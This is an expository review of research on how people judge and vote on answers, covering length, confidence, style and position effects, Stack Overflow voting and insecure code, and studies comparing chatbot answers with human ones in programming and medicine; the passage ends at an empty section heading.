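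Wu and Aji then asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. For accuracy, the crowd raters' judgments gave the short correct answers a score of 963 and the short answers with major errors 955. If these raters had noticed the errors but cared more about length, the gap should have widened when they were asked only about accuracy. More likely, they weren't reading closely. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, but could then choose almost at random. The graduates spent about two minutes on each comparison.

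It is hard to say what being an "expert" meant here, because the questions needed no special knowledge and the graduates' advantage may have been care more than learning. The graduates judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are less precise. The longer answers had room for more useful advice, so the crowd's preference for long correct answers over short correct ones could be sensible. Its preference for long answers full of major errors over short correct ones is much harder to defend.

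### Longer explanations for the same answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) kept the answer fixed while varying the length and confidence of its explanation. A model chose an answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question, then explained it in nine styles that combined three lengths with three degrees of confidence: "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". The longest explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and the degree of confidence, in about nine words. Each of the 179 participants in this experiment saw any given question in only one style and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

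Confident wording and longer explanations both strongly raised participants' estimates. The data were 25 times as likely if long explanations raised confidence more than short ones as they were if length made no difference. The evidence that short explanations raised confidence more than no explanation was even stronger. Such ratios measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effects.

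The extra words did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. If right and wrong answers are paired at random, participants trusted the right one more in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% with no explanation. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between 54% and 57% could be due to chance.

Participants had little means of checking the model's answers. In the trivia version, they were told not to look anything up. In the multiple-choice version, they also gave their own answers, which agreed with the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were no better at judging the model's answers than those who rated it lower, although self-ratings are a poor measure of expertise.

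Another 122 people saw the explanations that the models wrote by default, and generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Some of this overestimation may come from the choice of questions, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. As a result, the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time, which participants couldn't have known. The choice of questions does not explain the effect of length, because every style appeared with the same mix of questions.

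Confident wording can also be useful if the model is confident for good reason. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and in this study those probabilities were a much better guide to correctness than readers' estimates. They were higher for the right answer in 75 to 78% of pairs, compared with 59 to 60% for the estimates of people who read the default explanations. Steyvers and colleagues also found that when the wording happened to match the model's probability, so that "I am not sure" appeared only with doubtful answers, readers' confidence matched the correctness of the answers more closely. Readers' own answers did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell them which one is better.

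### From a laboratory rating to a vote on a live site

A vote total depends on the mix of voters, as in the invented example of passers-by and experts. If some of a site's voters chose as Wu and Aji's crowd did and the rest chose as the graduates did, a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one once the crowd-like voters made up about 70% of the total. The experiments did not measure the real proportion on any site.

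Adding more voters of the same kind would make the wrong answer more likely to win. If 101 people voted independently and each had a 58% chance of picking the wrong answer, that answer would win a majority about 95% of the time. A slight preference that would be hard to notice in any one voter could therefore decide which answer appears first. So small laboratory effects may matter for vote totals, even though they are weak evidence about any individual's judgement.

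Real voters have some advantages over paid raters. Some have a problem of their own to try the answer on, which no one in these experiments had. Paid raters also had to judge every answer, while a site visitor who can't tell whether an answer is right can leave without voting. If most such visitors leave, the people who vote will be better judges than a random sample of readers.

Nobody tells a visitor to look for mistakes, however. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who had just been told to check an answer for errors gave overall scores more closely related to those errors than raters who had only said how good the answer was. Voting on a site that only offers an upvote button is more like saying how good an answer is. Visitors also see who wrote an answer, and the Descartes experiment suggests that a name can outweigh the wording.

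The choice of subject also limits the comparison. Wu and Aji left out coding and mathematics because those answers take more effort to judge, and Hosking and colleagues used summaries, product descriptions and household advice. Kabir and colleagues later compared programming answers side by side. Such answers are harder for an outsider to judge by reading, but a programmer can test them more easily.

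All the generated answers came from models of 2023 and 2024. Current models make far fewer mistakes, so people who trust a fluent answer are misled less often. But the crowd workers barely marked down advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day, and the remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot than that one.

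## Side-by-side studies of human and generated answers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planned the style or the errors. A side-by-side study compares a person's answer to a real question with a model's, so any mistakes arise naturally. But the two answers usually differ in length, tone, layout and content, so it is hard to tell why readers prefer one.

The results also depend heavily on which human answers are used. An accepted answer on Stack Overflow has already satisfied the person who asked, while a doctor replying on Reddit may have written the answer quickly.

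### ChatGPT on Stack Overflow questions

In *Who Answers It Better?* (2023; final version 2024), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They spent about 216 hours checking its answers sentence by sentence against the accepted answers, official documentation and tutorials. They found wrong information in 52% of the answers and judged 77% verbose, meaning that an answer repeated itself, strayed from the question or included unnecessary background.

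Among the wrong answers, 54% showed that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question, 36% stated something untrue, and 28% contained faulty code (some had more than one kind of error). Of the code errors, 48% were errors of logic, 39% were misuses of a function or library or calls to one that didn't exist, and only 2% were syntax errors, which a computer rejects at once. Most of the faulty code therefore looked valid, and a reader would have had to run it or know the library to find the fault.

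Weighted by views, ChatGPT's error rate would be about 45%, which is closer than the 52% to what a typical visitor would have seen. Kabir and colleagues deliberately chose similar numbers of popular, average and unpopular questions. ChatGPT was wrong on 45% of the popular questions, which averaged about 29,000 views each, and on 58% of the unpopular ones, which averaged 42.

The study also gives no human error rate for comparison, because the graders used the accepted answers as part of their standard for correctness. They allowed for more than one right answer, though. They found that 78% of ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent with the accepted one in some way, so at least 26% of all its answers differed from the accepted one but were still correct.

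Kabir and colleagues also compared the wording of 2,000 pairs of answers. ChatGPT's answers were more formal and more often positive in tone (85% against 73%). ChatGPT used tentative words such as "perhaps" 10% less often than people did, but used words of certainty such as "always" no more often. The researchers also judged that people warned more often about what a fix might break.

### Twelve programmers choose

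To see how readers would react, the same team recruited 12 people, 11 of them students and one a working software engineer. The study used eight of the 517 questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered wrongly. For each question, participants read the accepted answer and ChatGPT's answer, unlabelled and in matching fonts and code formatting. They could search the web but couldn't use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Each had 20 minutes, enough for about five questions, and the researchers collected 56 rated pairs.

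| Average rating out of 5 | Accepted human answer | ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.41 | 3.21 |
| Usefulness | 4.21 | 3.42 |
| Conciseness | 4.16 | 3.69 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.89 | 3.98 |

The difference in comprehensiveness could be due to chance. Overall, participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. They failed to identify the wrong answer 39% of the time.

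People often confuse the last two figures, partly because an earlier version of the paper was inconsistent. Its abstract gave 39.34% as the share of cases in which participants preferred ChatGPT, but later text gave that share as 34.82% and used 39.34% for the errors that participants missed. Most press accounts reported that participants preferred ChatGPT in a minority of cases but left out that they preferred the human answer in about two comparisons in three.

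The paper also reports that 77% of the ChatGPT answers participants preferred were wrong, but this is weak evidence that wrong answers appealed to them more. The researchers had chosen questions so that five in eight of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. If correctness had made no difference and every question had come up equally often, 62.5% of the preferred ChatGPT answers would have been wrong. With only about 20 such preferences, the gap between 62.5% and 77% amounts to three answers. Everyone also saw the questions in the same order, and few can have reached the end, so the share of wrong answers they saw depended on which questions came first.

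The reversal claim depends on how often participants chose ChatGPT's answer when it was wrong. The published percentages imply about 43% if every question came up equally often, though the true figure could be well above or below that. The percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers out of 56, so they are best read as approximate. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that a typical programmer prefers a polished wrong answer to a right one, though it suggests that a large minority do.

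In interviews afterwards, when asked what had misled them, seven participants mentioned ChatGPT's logical, complete and readable explanations, and six mentioned their lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between self-rated expertise and missed errors, but 12 people are too few to rule one out. They noticed that participants caught obvious errors but tended to miss those that required documentation or a programming tool to check. However, two participants marked an answer as correct, and preferred it, despite an obvious error.

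Ten of the 12 participants said correctness had affected their preference, and six mentioned language style. Four of those six liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured manner, and the other two preferred Stack Overflow's casual style. One participant said of a generated answer, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

### Recent models on hardware questions

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, ran a similar comparison with much newer models. Their questions, also from Stack Overflow, were about hardware description languages, which engineers use to specify electronic circuits. One of four models (Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V4, GPT-5.4 or Gemini-3.1) answered each of the 363 questions. Nineteen engineers with one to three years' experience compared these answers with the accepted ones, one engineer per question.

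| Engineers' judgement | Accepted human answer | Generated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant, for example because it offers several overlapping solutions | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| Padded with unneeded background or summaries | 5.8% | 69.1% |
| Better to read (6.6% were ties) | 35.1% | 58.3% |

The engineers found most of the generated answers redundant, but more often than not they found them better to read. A reader may like an answer's headings and step-by-step explanation while seeing that half of it was unnecessary. So raters who complain that an answer is verbose won't necessarily vote against it.

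Labels identified each answer as the accepted one or a model's, so the engineers' opinions of language models could have affected every row of the table, in either direction. Preferring to read something is also much weaker than preferring it as the answer to a question, and Hu and colleagues didn't ask which answer the engineers would rather have had.

The engineers also judged how much of the accepted answer's core the model had covered. It covered all of it in 50.7% of cases, part of it in 41.3% and none of it in 7.7%. Hu and colleagues say that incomplete coverage is not a measure of incorrectness, so the combined 49.0% for the last two groups is not comparable with Kabir's 52%. A generated answer can solve the problem in a different way, or the accepted answer may include something unnecessary. The engineers also did not judge whether the accepted answer covered everything useful in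 the generated one.

### Medical answers and the difference in length

Comparisons on medical questions have more often favoured generated answers. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, used 195 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer the public. For each question, they paired a physician's reply from October 2022 with one they generated with ChatGPT that December. Three health professionals judged each pair without being told who wrote which reply, for a total of 585 evaluations. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of evaluations, and rated 78.5% of its replies good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'.

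ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at physicians' replies of above-median length, the preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4%, and for the longest quarter it fell to 62.0%. The shortest replies in that quarter had about 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168. The replies were therefore still not matched for length, and the study does not show which would be preferred if they were.

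ChatGPT's longer answers often contained extra advice. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote that it would probably be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number of a poison helpline. ChatGPT explained how to flush the eye, for how long, and which symptoms would need urgent care. All three judges preferred ChatGPT's reply, and they may have been right.

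On a question about a blow to the head, the three judges rated the physician's reply higher on average for the quality of its information (4.67 out of 5, against 4.33 for ChatGPT's). All three still preferred ChatGPT's reply, which scored 4.67 for empathy against the physician's 2.33. In this case, at least, manner seems to have mattered more to the judges than information.

The judges did not rate accuracy separately. They were also co-authors of the paper, which Ayers and colleagues acknowledge could have biased them. The 78.6% therefore shows that professionals preferred long, kind replies to terse ones from unpaid colleagues, but it is weak evidence of which replies were right. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (2025) repeated the comparison with a large online sample of the public. They too preferred the chatbot's replies, rating them higher for quality, empathy and trust.

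Crowd workers also often preferred GPT-4's responses to human ones in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), and gave length, elegant style and informativeness as reasons. But physicians did better than ChatGPT on questions about medication in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), even though their typical answer was shorter, at 77 words to ChatGPT's 186.

### Inaccurate medical answers of equal length

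Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, came closer to isolating the effect of accuracy. They took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health service, and generated answers to compare with GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. Four physicians judged whether each generated answer was accurate, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten answers without knowing the source. These were drawn from 30 high-accuracy generated answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 by doctors.

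| | Generated, high accuracy | Generated, low accuracy | Doctor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called it valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfying, out of 5 | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Likely to follow the advice, out of 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| How well readers understood it, out of 5 | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Average length in words | 44 | 40 | 47 |

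The low-accuracy generated answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' answers. The differences could be due to chance, except that readers clearly found the generated answers easier to understand. Length can't explain this, because the doctors' answers were if anything longer. Scores on a standard readability formula didn't differ significantly. But some of the doctors' answers had typing errors, odd punctuation and sentences that broke off, which such formulas don't measure. Readers may have been responding to carelessness in the doctors' answers as much as to polish in the generated ones.

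Shekar and colleagues conclude that the public trusts inaccurate generated advice too much, but their own results give some reason to doubt how inaccurate the advice was. They counted an answer as low accuracy if most of the four physicians rating it said "maybe" or worse, so an answer with three ratings of "maybe" and one "yes" counted even though no physician had called it wrong. These physicians also knew that a model had written the answers, and three of the four rated them as less accurate than the doctors' answers. When six other physicians judged all the generated and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy.

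If the physicians who knew the source were too harsh, some of the "low accuracy" answers were as good as the doctors', and readers were right to rate them that way. But the groups contained different people, so part of the disagreement may be between individual physicians. The safest conclusion is that readers without medical training gave high marks to answers that experts doubted. The experiment doesn't establish that they would prefer a plainly false answer to a true one.

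### When readers recognise the source

Kabir's participants saw no labels, but 81% of the time they correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT. They relied on its formal language, its length, its layout of heading, body and summary, and sometimes an error they thought no person would make. Their low marks for ChatGPT could therefore reflect a low opinion of ChatGPT as well as the faults they found. In the medication study, evaluators recognised nearly all of the chatbot's 70 answers, and the human answers did better there too.

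In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), nineteen researchers who worked with language models tried to tell human from generated text in nine languages, and were right 87.6% of the time on average. Ten of them also said which text they preferred for six sets of material in Chinese, Russian and Arabic.

Annotators generally preferred the human text for Chinese essays and answers from the question-and-answer site Zhihu, where they almost always recognised the source. They chose generated text at least two thirds of the time for Russian and Arabic summaries and Arabic tweets, where they recognised the source less often. Among annotators who judged the same Russian news articles, the one who identified every source correctly favoured the human versions, while two who were less accurate favoured the generated ones.

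Wang and colleagues suggest that people favour writing by their peers once they recognise it, and otherwise lean towards the machine's. The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because the annotators could choose the human text, either of two generated versions, or none of them. Someone who picked one of the three texts at random would choose a generated one two thirds of the time, which matches the lower end of the result.

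The preference for recognisable human writing may also arise because generated text is easiest to recognise where it is worst, in which case annotators were choosing the better text. They complained that the generated Chinese essays were wordy and shallow and offered little insight. But for emotional questions from Zhihu users, three of four annotators preferred the generated answers, partly because some of the human ones were mean.

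Labels allow a cleaner test because researchers can attribute the same text to a doctor or to AI. In another experiment by Shekar and colleagues, readers trusted high-accuracy generated answers more when they were labeled "doctor" rather than "AI", but the label had no such effect for low-accuracy answers. In the larger repetition of Ayers's study, people rated replies as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, regardless of who actually had. Chatbot replies attributed to a physician received the highest empathy ratings.

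On a live site, the author's name serves as a label for who wrote the answer. A generated answer posted under a person's name benefits from its polished writing and avoids any prejudice against machines, unless readers notice that it was generated. They may then mark it down even when it is right. By 2023, programmers could often tell that an answer was generated, at least when they could compare it with a human one.

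### How accurate generated answers are now

The 52% error rate was only one estimate, even for models of that period. In *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2024) tested another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, on Python and JavaScript questions posted to Stack Overflow in 2022. The first author, an experienced programmer in both languages, spent 140 hours checking 200 answers by hand and judged 71 to 75% of them accurate.

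These questions were not in the model's training data, which ended in June 2021, so memory can't explain the better result. Using two very widely used languages may have helped, and so may the length of the answers, which were 66% shorter than the human ones and had less room for a false statement. ChatGPT's answers in Kabir's study were about a quarter longer than the accepted ones. If any wrong information fails an answer, the longest answers will be the most likely to fail, including some whose main solution works.

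Kabir and colleagues also tried GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, on 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. It answered six correctly. If it had corrected the same share of all the errors and introduced no new ones, the overall error rate would have fallen from 52% to about 37%. Several generations of models have been released since.

The most direct recent evidence on accuracy comes from *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026), which used the same forum as Ayers and colleagues. In June 2025, the team collected 50 new questions from the forum, along with the most upvoted physician reply to each. That August, they put the questions to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four doctors then rated every reply in ten areas, including accuracy and safety.

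| Study | Model | Questions | Finding on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | GPT-3 | 150 medical | 56% of answers in the high-accuracy group |
| Hasan and colleagues | text-davinci-003 | 200 on Python and JavaScript | 71 to 75% of answers accurate |
| Kabir and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 517 on programming | 48% of answers free of wrong information |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 medical | More than 90% of doctors' ratings agreed that the answer was accurate |

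The rows use different standards, so they don't form a single trend. Each rating in the last row is one doctor's opinion of one answer, and more than 90% agreement doesn't mean that more than 90% of the answers were free of errors. Still, the result is much better than those of the older models.

The physicians' replies scored significantly lower than the generated ones on accuracy and in every other area except references. In nine of the ten areas, at least 45% of their ratings were negative. Cornelisse and colleagues note that these were examples of public replies, written without access to the patient and by people whose specialty was unconfirmed, and don't treat them as a measure of how well physicians practise. The assessors were also investigators on the project. They didn't know which model had written an answer, but they could probably tell a casual Reddit reply from a chatbot's.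 Since the physicians' replies scored lower in almost every area, some of the lower marks for accuracy may reflect the assessors' reaction to brevity or tone, which can influence doctors as well as other readers.

*Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* (2026) found a similar result. Chatbots scored higher than a group of experts for accuracy and completeness on patients' questions about weight-loss surgery, and gave fewer misleading or potentially harmful answers. Of 560 chatbot answers, 426 (76%) received the top grade, for being both accurate and comprehensive. The researchers had chosen general questions that they expected chatbots could answer.

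For programming, Hu and colleagues tested the newest models but measured coverage, so their results can't update the 52% error rate. That figure describes a free chatbot from 2023, so it would be wrong to quote it for models several generations later. For everyday medical questions, the evidence now suggests that readers who pick the fuller, more polished reply will often also pick the more accurate one.

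The advantage depends on the task. Cornelisse and colleagues also had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turn case notes for invented cancer patients into letters from a specialist to a family doctor. Four oncologists assessed the letters, and neither model reached 90% agreement on accuracy. The patient's details in such a letter have to be right, and a reader who hasn't seen the notes can't tell from the prose whether they are.

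## Votes on human answers: how well they tracked correctness before chatbots

If voters miss errors in generated answers, the problem is new only if they used to catch errors in human answers. Stack Exchange publishes its records, so researchers have been able to study tens of millions of votes from before ChatGPT. Most studies asked what attracts votes, and only a few also checked whether the answers were correct.

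### What predicted a vote

In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) used about five million posts and 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities between 2009 and September 2014. They reconstructed what each answer looked like just before someone voted for it or accepted it, including its place on the page, length, score, readability and author's reputation.

They then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that an answer gets the vote. They scaled every feature from 0 to 1 to compare the weights, and fitted the model separately for pages with different numbers of answers, from 2 to 20.

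The two features with the most weight were position on the page and "word share", an answer's share of all the words in the answers to that question. A 300-word answer next to two 100-word answers has a word share of 60%. The number of words had a slightly negative weight, so voters favoured answers that were long compared with the other answers to the same question, not long answers in general. Readability had little weight, but the formula for it counts only the lengths of words and sentences, so it would miss the effect of headings or a clear layout.

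Position and word share both gained weight as the number of answers grew, and the model predicted votes better. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that people faced with many answers stop comparing them carefully and rely on simple cues. The order of posting had little weight, which counts against the alternative explanation that later answers improve on earlier ones, since voters should then favour the newest answer. The researchers could not rule out that people who vote late, when a page already has many answers, are less careful than those who vote early. They also could not fully separate the cues from quality, since a longer answer may be more informative and a higher one may be there because it is better.

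Askers relied on position and word share even more than voters did, even though an asker can try an answer on the original problem. This may be because askers need less reputation than voters, and many are beginners. The correlation between an answer's score and its acceptance was only 0.1 to 0.2, so voters and askers often disagreed.

Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although acceptance does not change the text. They may reasonably have taken acceptance as a sign that the answer worked, but in that case their votes partly repeated the asker's judgement instead of adding new evidence. Stack Overflow also moved accepted answers to the top of the page in those years, so some of the extra votes may have come from the new position.

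### Longer answers and commented code

*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (Amendola, Rulli and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference for length in 24,496 questions posted since 2017. The accepted answer was the longest 63% of the time. Because each question had only about 2.2 answers on average, askers choosing at random would have picked the longest 46 to 50% of the time. Accepted answers averaged 1,160 characters, and the others averaged 754.

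The sample included only questions that both men and women had answered, and these were more popular than average. The researchers didn't know when askers had accepted an answer, so they left out any answer posted after the accepted one. The accepted answer was therefore always the last one counted. Someone who answers last can read the earlier answers and add what is missing, which would make the answer both longer and better. Amendola and colleagues report similar results for a larger set that included answers posted up to a day after the accepted one.

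They also asked crowd workers with jobs in information technology to choose between two answers to the same question without seeing scores or authors' names. The workers' choice matched the accepted answer for 66% of 184 questions, where guessing would give 50%. But the workers often disagreed with one another (their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), perhaps because both answers were often good. The comparison measures agreement between two sets of readers, not whether the answers were correct.

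Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test with 91 participants on an imitation of Stack Overflow, described in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness*. They wrote three questions about Python and three answers to each, with code that produced the same or very similar results. They then varied the code comments, which are notes in a program that explain it to readers and that the computer ignores. Participants rated each answer's helpfulness on a seven-point scale.

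| Comments in the code | Novices' average rating | Experienced programmers' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| On separate lines | 5.60 | 5.48 |
| At the ends of lines of code | 4.70 | 5.10 |
| None | 4.07 | 4.39 |

Both groups gave higher ratings to code with comments, by more than a point when the comments were on their own lines. Since the programs did much the same thing, this supports the claim that presentation affects ratings when answers are equally correct. The higher ratings weren't necessarily a mistake, because participants were judging helpfulness, and comments can make code easier to adapt.

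Neither an answer's position nor its displayed score (10, 3 or 0) made a detectable difference in this experiment. Figl and colleagues suggest that with only three answers, participants could read them all and didn't need shortcuts. Participants were also told to read and rate every answer, whereas visitors to the real site can stop at the first.

### Moving an answer up the page

Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, tested the effect of position by showing real answers in random order to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers saw ten questions from a Stack Exchange site for learners of English, each with either two or eight answers, and chose the answer they thought most correct. In one version, they saw no scores. In the other, each answer had a random score, which the workers believed was the number of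 people who had chosen it before, and the answers were sorted with the highest scores first.

When workers saw eight answers with scores, the top four received 68% of the choices. When they saw two answers with scores, the top one received 58%. Both figures would have been 50% if workers had ignored position. After accounting for position, the size of a score made no detectable difference. Without scores, workers still preferred the upper answers when there were eight, but chose the second more often when there were two. The researchers could not explain this exception.

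The text of the answers did influence the workers' choices. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman averaged each answer's popularity over all the positions it had appeared in, then correlated these averages between the versions with and without scores. The correlation was 0.67 for pages with two answers and 0.80 for pages with eight, so people largely agreed on which answers they liked. The researchers treat this agreement as a sign of quality, but their definition of quality includes how well an answer is written, so the workers could have agreed about style as much as about correctness.

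Until August 2009, Stack Overflow listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest. It then switched to random order, which allowed a natural experiment on how position affects votes. The researchers looked at votes for one of two tied answers, about 200,000 before the change and 2.8 million after it. The older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when it always came first than when the order was random.

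On pages with 15 answers, the older of the two won about 45% of these votes under the old rule, which listed it first, and 35% under the new rule, which ordered the two at random. Random order puts the older answer first half the time. If it still won 45% of the votes in those cases, it must have won about 25% when it came second, so coming first would have nearly doubled its chances. Few pages have 15 answers, and the effect was smaller on pages with fewer.

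An answer's position on the page can magnify a small preference for style. Suppose two answers are tied and the next voter slightly prefers the one with neater formatting. That vote moves it above the other, and later voters who don't care about formatting may choose it because it comes first. The same process helps a correct answer if the first voters notice that it is correct.

The researchers also compared their experiment with 790,000 real votes on non-technical Stack Exchange pages with two answers. The top answer's share of the votes was almost the same in both, even though the site sorted answers by real scores and the experiment sorted them at random. They conclude that position often matters more than quality. But the shares could also match because real voters rely less on position than paid workers do, while the top answer on the site really is better.

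### Separating early votes from quality

An answer that gets many votes early usually gets many later too. The early votes may have attracted the later ones, or the answer may be good enough to earn both. An ordinary regression cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the records contain no independent measure of quality.

Dev and colleagues tried to solve this problem with an instrumental variable, which here means something that changes the number of early votes but has no other connection with later votes. They used the timing of each answer, measured by how long after the question it was posted and whether it came first, second or later. An answer posted sooner has more time to collect early votes, even if it is no better than a later one.

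Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers posted an hour sooner get an average of two more early votes and one more later vote. If posting sooner helps only by bringing in early votes, the two early votes must have produced the later one, so each early vote produces half a later vote on average. Answer quality doesn't affect this estimate as long as sooner and later answers are equally good on average. Timing also affects an answer's position, so the actual analysis used the two measures of timing to estimate the effects of early votes and position together.

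The researchers applied this method to the Stack Exchange sites for English, mathematics and computer users (Super User). The table gives their estimates of how strongly the first 5% of votes and the resulting position affected later votes.

| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, with instrument | Position, ordinary regression | Position, with instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
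| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

With the instrument, the estimated effect of early votes fell by about half on every site but did not disappear. If the method is sound, early votes do attract later ones, but much of the apparent link between them exists because early and late voters like the same answers. Voters may like those answers for their accuracy, their style or both, as in the experiment with random positions.

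The position estimates are harder to interpret. The paper numbers positions from 1 at the top, so a positive effect would literally mean that answers lower down get more votes. Dev and colleagues interpret it as an advantage for answers higher up, which makes sense only if they reversed the scale. Stack Overflow's 2009 change to the order of answers is more direct evidence that position matters.

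The method also assumes that timing affects later votes only through early votes and position, which nobody can test fully. Burghardt and colleagues cite earlier research that found that the first people to answer on Stack Overflow tend to have higher reputations. If experts answer first and write better answers, timing is related to quality, and the method will overestimate the effect of early votes. Dev and colleagues adjusted for each author's reputation but acknowledge that reputation is an imperfect measure of expertise.

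They used a different instrument to study the effect of an author's status: the popularity of the questions the author had previously answered. Someone who happens to answer popular questions gains more points and badges without necessarily knowing more. Gold badges, the rarest kind, substantially increased the votes on an answer, and the effect was 1.6 to 2.2 times as large as an ordinary regression implied. The reputation score had only a small effect.

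### Votes and faulty code

None of the studies so far checked whether the answers were correct. Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018), in *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, checked 217,818 Stack Overflow posts for one kind of fault, the misuse of programming interfaces (APIs). An API is the set of commands through which a program uses someone else's software, and programmers can misuse it by, for example, calling commands in the wrong order or leaving out a necessary check.

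The researchers built a tool that learned the usual patterns of use from more than 380,000 Java code collections on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They then looked for posts that broke these patterns. The tool flagged 31% of the posts for possible misuse that could crash a program or stop it from releasing resources such as memory. The researchers concluded that accepted or upvoted posts were not necessarily more reliable than others.

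The 31% is not an ordinary error rate, because an author may leave out a safety check to keep an example short and expect readers to add it, and code that departs from common practice can still be right. But a reader who copies the example unchanged into a program can end up with the fault.

Votes tracked correctness less well in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The researchers searched Stack Overflow for Java code that used security software and kept the pieces that appeared in similar form more than once. They read the code and labelled it using fixed criteria, such as weak encryption or a password written into the program, which gave them 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones.

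The insecure answers had an average score of 14, and the secure ones 5. Of the 536 accepted answers, 239 (45%) were insecure, the same share as in the whole sample, so acceptance did not indicate whether an answer was secure. Even among 72 answers by users with at least 20,000 reputation points, 26 were insecure.

Part of the difference in scores comes from page views. Pages with insecure answers had about 36,500 views on average, and those with secure answers had about 18,700. Dividing average scores by average views gives about 3.8 points per 10,000 views for insecure answers and 2.7 for secure ones, so views alone don't explain the difference. This adjustment is crude. The averages also mix answers to different questions, so they don't show how often an insecure answer outscored a secure one on the same page.

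Insecure code can also solve the problem that the asker noticed. When a program connects to a website, it should check the site's certificate, a digital proof of identity. If the check fails, the program may refuse to connect. Some answers in the study got around this by accepting every certificate. The error message disappears and a voter who tests the code will see it work, but an impostor can now pose as the website. Of the 505 answers about secure connections, 70% were insecure.

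The study is good evidence that voters miss a fault that doesn't show up in normal use, but weak evidence about wrong answers in general, because a program that prints the wrong result is much easier to catch. Fischer and colleagues did not measure style, so their results don't show whether the insecure answers were better written. They sampled only repeated code, partly because people view it more often.

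### Tests, comments and edits

Some of the preference for the top answer may come from people testing it. A visitor with a broken program may try the first answer, find that it works, upvote it and leave. That vote is evidence that the answer works, but not that it is better than the answers below it, which the visitor never tried. Testing cannot explain the preference in the experiment with questions about English, where workers had nothing to run, but it could explain some votes on programming sites. Late votes could then be more informative than early ones, even if they go mostly to answers already ahead.

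*An Empirical Study of Developers' Discussions about Security Challenges* (2021) reports that about 70% of Stack Overflow questions have an accepted answer, and takes this as a sign that the discussion often helps the person who asked. But the accepted answers that are insecure show that an asker can be satisfied with code that is unsafe for everyone who uses it later.

Some of the insecure answers may have gone out of date. Several of the security criteria rule out old versions of encryption software, so an answer may have followed normal practice when people voted for it. However, It Will Never Work in Theory's *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2022) describes research by Haoxiang Zhang and colleagues, who found that some answers were already obsolete when posted. They advised readers to check the comments under an answer for signs that it no longer applies.

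A comment that points out an error doesn't change the answer's score, so readers who look only at the score can miss the error. The insecure answers had more comments on average than the secure ones, and some of these may have been warnings. Users can also edit each other's answers. If someone corrects a mistake, the answer keeps its earlier votes, so an answer that is now correct may have earned its score while it was wrong. A program or search engine that copies only the code and the score will include these edits but omit any warnings in the comments.

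## Votes on generated answers posted to live sites

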